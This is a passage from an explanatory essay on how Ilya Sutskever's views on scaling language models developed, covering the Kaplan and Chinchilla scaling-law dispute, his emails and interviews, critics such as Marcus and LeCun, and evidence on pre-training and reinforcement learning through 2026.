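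Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that adds three parts to predict a model's loss: a minimum of 1.69, a part that shrinks as the network grows, and another that shrinks as the data grow. For a model with GPT-3's size and data, the network part is about 0.06 and the data part about 0.25. By this estimate, limited data added about four times as much to GPT-3's loss as limited size did. The case for scaling still held, but the correction showed that OpenAI had overemphasized size.

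Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter happens to fall within the range of 4 to 32 examples per parameter that Sutskever suggested in 2015. But Sutskever meant his rule of thumb to prevent overfitting, while Hoffmann and colleagues were looking for the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the disagreement between the two groups to Kaplan's decision to leave out embedding parameters, combined with the use of small models. The omission matters little for large models. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, embeddings make up 31% of the smallest GPT-3 model but only 0.4% of the largest. Between those two models, the full parameter count grows about 1,400-fold and the count without embeddings about 2,000-fold, so leaving embeddings out makes the best network size seem to grow faster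 than it does. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study under Kaplan's conditions, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result by training models and identified three causes of its disagreement with Chinchilla. Kaplan's group had not counted the computation in the last layer, had used a warm-up period (an initial phase with smaller training steps) that was too long for small models, and had not tuned the training settings separately for each model size. After Porian and colleagues corrected all three, their results agreed very closely with Chinchilla. The two explanations overlap, since the last layer's computation comes from the parameters that convert the network's output back into tokens.

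### Sutskever's emails on compute

Sutskever's emails show what he thought about scale before GPT existed. OpenAI (2024) published several of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, during its legal dispute with Musk, a co-founder. OpenAI chose the emails to support its side and redacted some passages, but they are better evidence of Sutskever's views than later interviews because he wrote them at the time.

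In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI was out of reach because researchers lacked key ideas, though computers might be too slow as well. He wrote that massive clusters of computers were well worth having but "play a less important role". He listed unsupervised learning among the unsolved problems and added that "we're also doing pretty badly with language right now".

By June 2017 his emphasis had changed, and he wrote that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly." Previously, a large cluster let a laboratory run more experiments, but not much bigger ones. Now researchers could combine hundreds of GPUs to run an experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle, in a similar time. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

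In another email that July, he argued that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments and use a bigger model if training is faster. If computers were too slow, he wrote, "no amount of cleverness will result in AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000. But he wrote that several key ideas were still missing, including how to use knowledge of one thing to learn another and how to adapt to unfamiliar situations. He expected researchers to find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware.

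Sutskever's position in 2017 was weaker than the scaling hypothesis. He regarded compute as necessary, and as a way to discover the missing ideas, but not as a substitute for them. He also did not present language models as the main route to AGI. In the June email he described self-play, in which programs improve by competing with one another, as "a key path to AGI", and wrote much more about the video game Dota 2 and robotics than about text. Both emails came after the sentiment neuron. As late as January 2018, his co-founder Greg Brockman still described self-play as OpenAI's credible path.

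### Who deserves credit for GPT-3

The GPT-3 paper lists what each of its 31 authors did. It describes Sutskever as "an early advocate for scaling large generative likelihood models", meaning models trained to give real data a high probability, and says he advised Radford and four others. According to the same list, Kaplan and McCandlish "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains", Radford first demonstrated few-shot learning in language models, and Amodei "designed and led the research". Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder and Amodei ran the pre-training experiments. The list does not credit Sutskever with building the model, running the experiments or writing the paper. He co-wrote the earlier papers on the sentiment neuron, the first GPT and GPT-2, but not the scaling-law paper.

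Sutskever gave a similar account in his 2024 award talk, where he credited his former collaborators Radford, Kaplan and Amodei with making pre-training work.

Amodei has in turn credited Sutskever with influencing him. He told Patel that they met just before OpenAI started and that one of the first things Sutskever said was "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that models will learn if researchers give them good data and enough capacity and avoid numerical problems. He had already seen speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu improve with larger networks and more data, and the remark persuaded him that the pattern was general. But it was Radford's work on the first GPT that convinced him about language in particular. Amodei described himself as the one who later formalized many of these ideas.

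Dario Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*, 2024) that Sutskever "might've been the first one" with such views on scaling, though others reached them at around the same time. Amodei was recalling events from years earlier, but by then he was running a competitor to OpenAI and had little reason to exaggerate Sutskever's part. He has also said he was an early believer himself, telling Fortune (2023) that he belonged to a group at OpenAI that believed in scaling more strongly than most of their colleagues.

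Sutskever told Clearer Thinking that GPT-3 had needed enough compute, an architecture that could use it, and the belief that a larger network with more data would be worth building. The documents connect him most clearly with that belief.

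## How far he said scale would go, and how that has held up

Sutskever thought a network like GPT-3 was worth building, but he does not seem to have said that scaling alone would produce general intelligence. When interviewers raised the question, he usually answered that some further idea would be needed. Between 2015 and 2023 he said firmly that larger networks would keep improving. He argued more cautiously that a network trained to predict the next word could come to understand the world as well as people do, or better.

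### Bigger is better

By 2015, other researchers knew Sutskever for his belief in larger networks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning in Montreal, said in a talk that year that Sutskever "keeps saying, bigger is better". Bengio agreed up to a point, because many networks of the time were too small, or had trained too briefly, to memorize even their training data, so a larger one was almost sure to do better. But he thought size was "not going to be enough", and named reasoning and unsupervised learning among the remaining challenges. Sutskever also regarded unsupervised learning as unsolved that year, so their views were closer than Bengio's remark suggests.

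At the AI Frontiers conference in November 2018, Sutskever reviewed the years since AlexNet and concluded that people should take the near-term arrival of AGI seriously as a possibility, a weaker claim than predicting that it would arrive by a certain date. Much of his evidence came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to a high score. OpenAI had used it to train programs to play Dota 2 and to control a robot hand.

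In April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, Sutskever said that gains from scaling would come more slowly (Stanford eCorner, *The Future of Deep Learning*, 2023). He explained that progress from the first GPT to GPT-3 had been fast because companies already owned the computers and only had to use more of them for a single training run. Further growth required new data centres, which take time to build. His co-founder Sam Altman had reportedly said that larger language models had reached their limit. Asked about this, Sutskever suggested that Altman might have meant that "the age of easy scaling has ended". He said that a larger network would of course be better, but would take great effort and expense. He expected many other improvements to keep progress robust, and systems five to ten years later to be "much, much better".

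This was a good forecast. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, and one common explanation was that even the richest companies needed time to build data centres.

### Surpassing the people who wrote the text

Sutskever returned to the link between prediction and understanding in several interviews in March 2023. He told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that text is a projection of the world, so a network that predicts text accurately must learn about the people and events behind it. He conceded to Craig Smith, host of the podcast Eye on AI, that such networks learn statistical regularities, but said this was more significant than it sounded because predicting data really well requires understanding the process that produced the data.

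In an interview with Patel the same month, he disputed the idea that a network trained to imitate people can never surpass them. He argued that a user could ask a good enough network what a person of exceptional insight and ability would do. Such a person may not exist, he said, but there is a fair chance that the network could extrapolate from the people who do.

A network can plausibly outperform the people it learned from by canceling out their individual mistakes. Suppose 11 people each answer 70% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority answer is then right about 92% of the time, so a network that learns from all of them and gives their most common answer will beat each of them. In Sutskever's stronger version of this claim, the network also produces insights that nobody in the training data had. This requires the network to generalize well beyond its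 data, and he later called poor generalization the most fundamental weakness of these models.

### Whether scale would be enough

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Sutskever said he expected AGI to come from deep learning plus some further ideas, probably including self-play. In March 2023 he told Patel that the existing approach would go very far, but that AGI would probably not take exactly that form. He expected the next approach to combine ideas from the past.

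He also named particular limits. He told Smith that it matters what you scale. He said deep learning was the first method to produce something valuable from enormous amounts of compute, but researchers might find a small change that made scaling it work even better. He thought models needed to learn more from less data, as people do. When Patel asked about the supply of text, Sutskever said there was still plenty but it would run out at some point. He also said that if language models turned out to have little economic value by 2030, the likely reason would be unreliability.

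All of this is consistent with his 2017 emails, in which he called compute necessary but said key ideas were missing. The weakness of his position is that it is so vague about how much was missing that almost any outcome short of complete failure would fit it. "Some ideas" could mean a minor adjustment or another 20 years of research, and Sutskever admitted that people might later argue about whether the twist had been big enough to count.

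### The critics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that scaling laws are observed trends that may stop, not laws of nature. He also pointed out that they measure how well a model predicts words, not comprehension, and that larger models had not become correspondingly more truthful or reliable. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

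Sutskever's argument about prediction only partly answers the point about comprehension. It gives a reason to expect better prediction to bring some understanding, but no way to calculate how much. He largely conceded the problem with truthfulness. He told Smith he hoped to stop models from making things up by improving a later stage of training, in which people rate the model's answers, so he did not expect larger-scale pre-training to solve this by itself. Marcus was wrong if he meant that progress was about to stop, since GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than GPT-3.

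LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, made several objections, which have fared very differently:

- Text leaves out common knowledge about the physical world. In January 2022, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table. If you push the table, the object moves with it, and he thought no language model would ever learn this because nobody writes it down. Later GPT models answered such questions easily.
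- Errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and 500 tokens, that is only 0.7%. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but newer models often notice their errors and correct them. The result also depends heavily on e, and with an error rate of 0.01% the figure is 95%.
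- People learn from far less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice.

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever agreed that the driving example was true. He said part of the explanation could be that evolution has given people excellent vision. He believed that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, although a child of that age has seen little of the world. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people learn those efficiently too. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning, which makes this the objection that has held up best.

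### "We have but one internet"

In November 2024, six months after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. At NeurIPS the following month he said that pre-training as people knew it would unquestionably end. Compute was still growing, he said, thanks to better chips and bigger clusters, but data was not, because "we have but one internet". He mentioned agents, training data written by AI, and using more compute when a model answers as possible successors. He had already told Patel in 2023 that text would run out, and by 2024 he was treating this as a present problem.

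In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He said 100 times more scale would make things different "for sure", but he did not believe it would transform everything. He expected existing methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

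His main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who does well at competitive programming after practising for 10,000 hours and memorizing every technique, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who does well after 100 hours. He suspected that companies were making the problem worse by choosing reinforcement-learning tasks that resembled the tests they wanted to score well on. This would explain why models did so well on tests yet, when asked to fix a bug, might introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

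Three days after the interview came out, Sutskever posted a clarification. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder described this as walking back his comments, but he had already told Patel that the existing approach "will continue to improve", so the post mainly corrected the impression left by "peter out".

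These later statements do not contradict his claim that larger networks keep improving. He also still described text as the world "as projected by people onto text", but if models generalize poorly, it is harder to believe that one could extrapolate to a person wiser than anyone in its data. He had never claimed that scale was sufficient, but he came to think that more was missing. In 2023 he spoke of a possible twist on the existing method, and in 2025 of a kind of system that "we don't know how to build". He also suggested that human neurons may do more computation than people think, which would weaken the argument of his 2014 talk.

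By then Sutskever was running Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest competitors. The view that ideas matter more than compute suits such a company, but he had said long before he founded it that ideas were missing.

### Pre-training since GPT-4

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, published evidence on whether pre-training had plateaued: the company's measurements of pre-training loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

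The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code that the company had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year at first, then about 17% a year.

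Sutskever's remark about a plateau fairly described OpenAI in 2024. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better. The plateau ended with GPT-5.3, when loss began to fall quickly. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as confirmation that pre-training had merely become unfashionable.

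The measurements are in some doubt. OpenAI acknowledged that the test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the same passage has 900 tokens instead of 1,000, each token carries more information and is harder to guess, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. The change in tokenization could therefore have hidden some progress before 2026.

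The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. If so, the plateau reflected one company's difficulties rather than a general limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released a curve for Anthropic, where loss has also fallen over time. Neither company's curve shows how much text or compute went into each model. The 2026 models may have depended on new sources of data or new ways of using old data. In that case, pre-training as people knew it in 2024 may indeed have ended, even though the gains continued.

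### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 even though OpenAI's pre-training loss barely moved. Companies were giving pre-trained models problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, letting them write out long chains of reasoning, and using reinforcement learning to make the successful reasoning more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

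Pre-training can explain little of that difference. Lorica attributes much of it to reinforcement learning, but o3 also used more compute per answer because it wrote out its reasoning first. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. The three also depend on one another, since reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning.

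The timing suggests that reinforcement learning was important. In November 2026, another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, observed that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025, as one would expect if Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Epoch AI also found that progress had not accelerated on one test, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on those conditions. That fits Sutskever's complaint that such training improves what it targets and carries over poorly to other things.

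In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reported that better pre-training has an effect of its own, with OpenAI's newer models becoming much smarter even without writing out any reasoning. He also disagreed with Sutskever about where progress comes from. Pachocki called new algorithms largely "discoveries along the path of scaling" and said that progress on them tends to go together with access to compute. Sutskever had told Patel that testing a new idea rarely takes the largest computers. AlexNet needed two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

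Reasoning models are evidence for both Sutskever's view and Pachocki's. The models required a new idea, as Sutskever would stress, and OpenAI had the compute to develop it. Pachocki's position is close to the one Sutskever took in 2017, when he expected researchers with enough hardware to find the missing algorithms.

### Scaling when the data run out

Sutskever's forecast about pre-training assumed that more compute is of limited use without more text. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training networks on fixed datasets, with several passes through the same text. Large networks normally overfit when trained this way, so the researchers used much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. They also averaged the predictions of several versions of the network, as Krizhevsky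 had done for the winning AlexNet entry. With both changes, loss kept falling as compute increased, without more data.

For 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla rule gives 250 billion parameters. With 10²⁹ operations, about 300,000 times the compute used for GPT-3, the researchers' formula gives roughly 7,000 times as many, spread over all the averaged networks. This is a huge extrapolation, since some of the experiments used only 50 million tokens and the researchers tested their training settings at no more than 16 times the compute from which they had derived them. The result shows that a fixed supply of text need not stop progress, but not how far the gains would continue at the size of a commercial model. Sutskever had allowed for something like this when he told Patel that "souped-up pre-training" with a different recipe might come next.

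### Mathematics and ordinary work

The strongest evidence that existing methods had not petered out a year after the interview comes from mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. By then the model had also helped solve long-standing open problems.

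These results are hard to explain if models only repeat memorized techniques. But they do not show that scale alone was enough, since OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can often check whether an answer or proof is correct.

Office work is further from being solved. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model does knowledge work on a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

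That imbalance may explain part of the gap Sutskever described in 2025 between how well models do on tests and how well they do ordinary work. But GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, which suggests that models have become better at handling new situations. Sutskever also estimated in 2025 that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, which means between 2030 and 2045.
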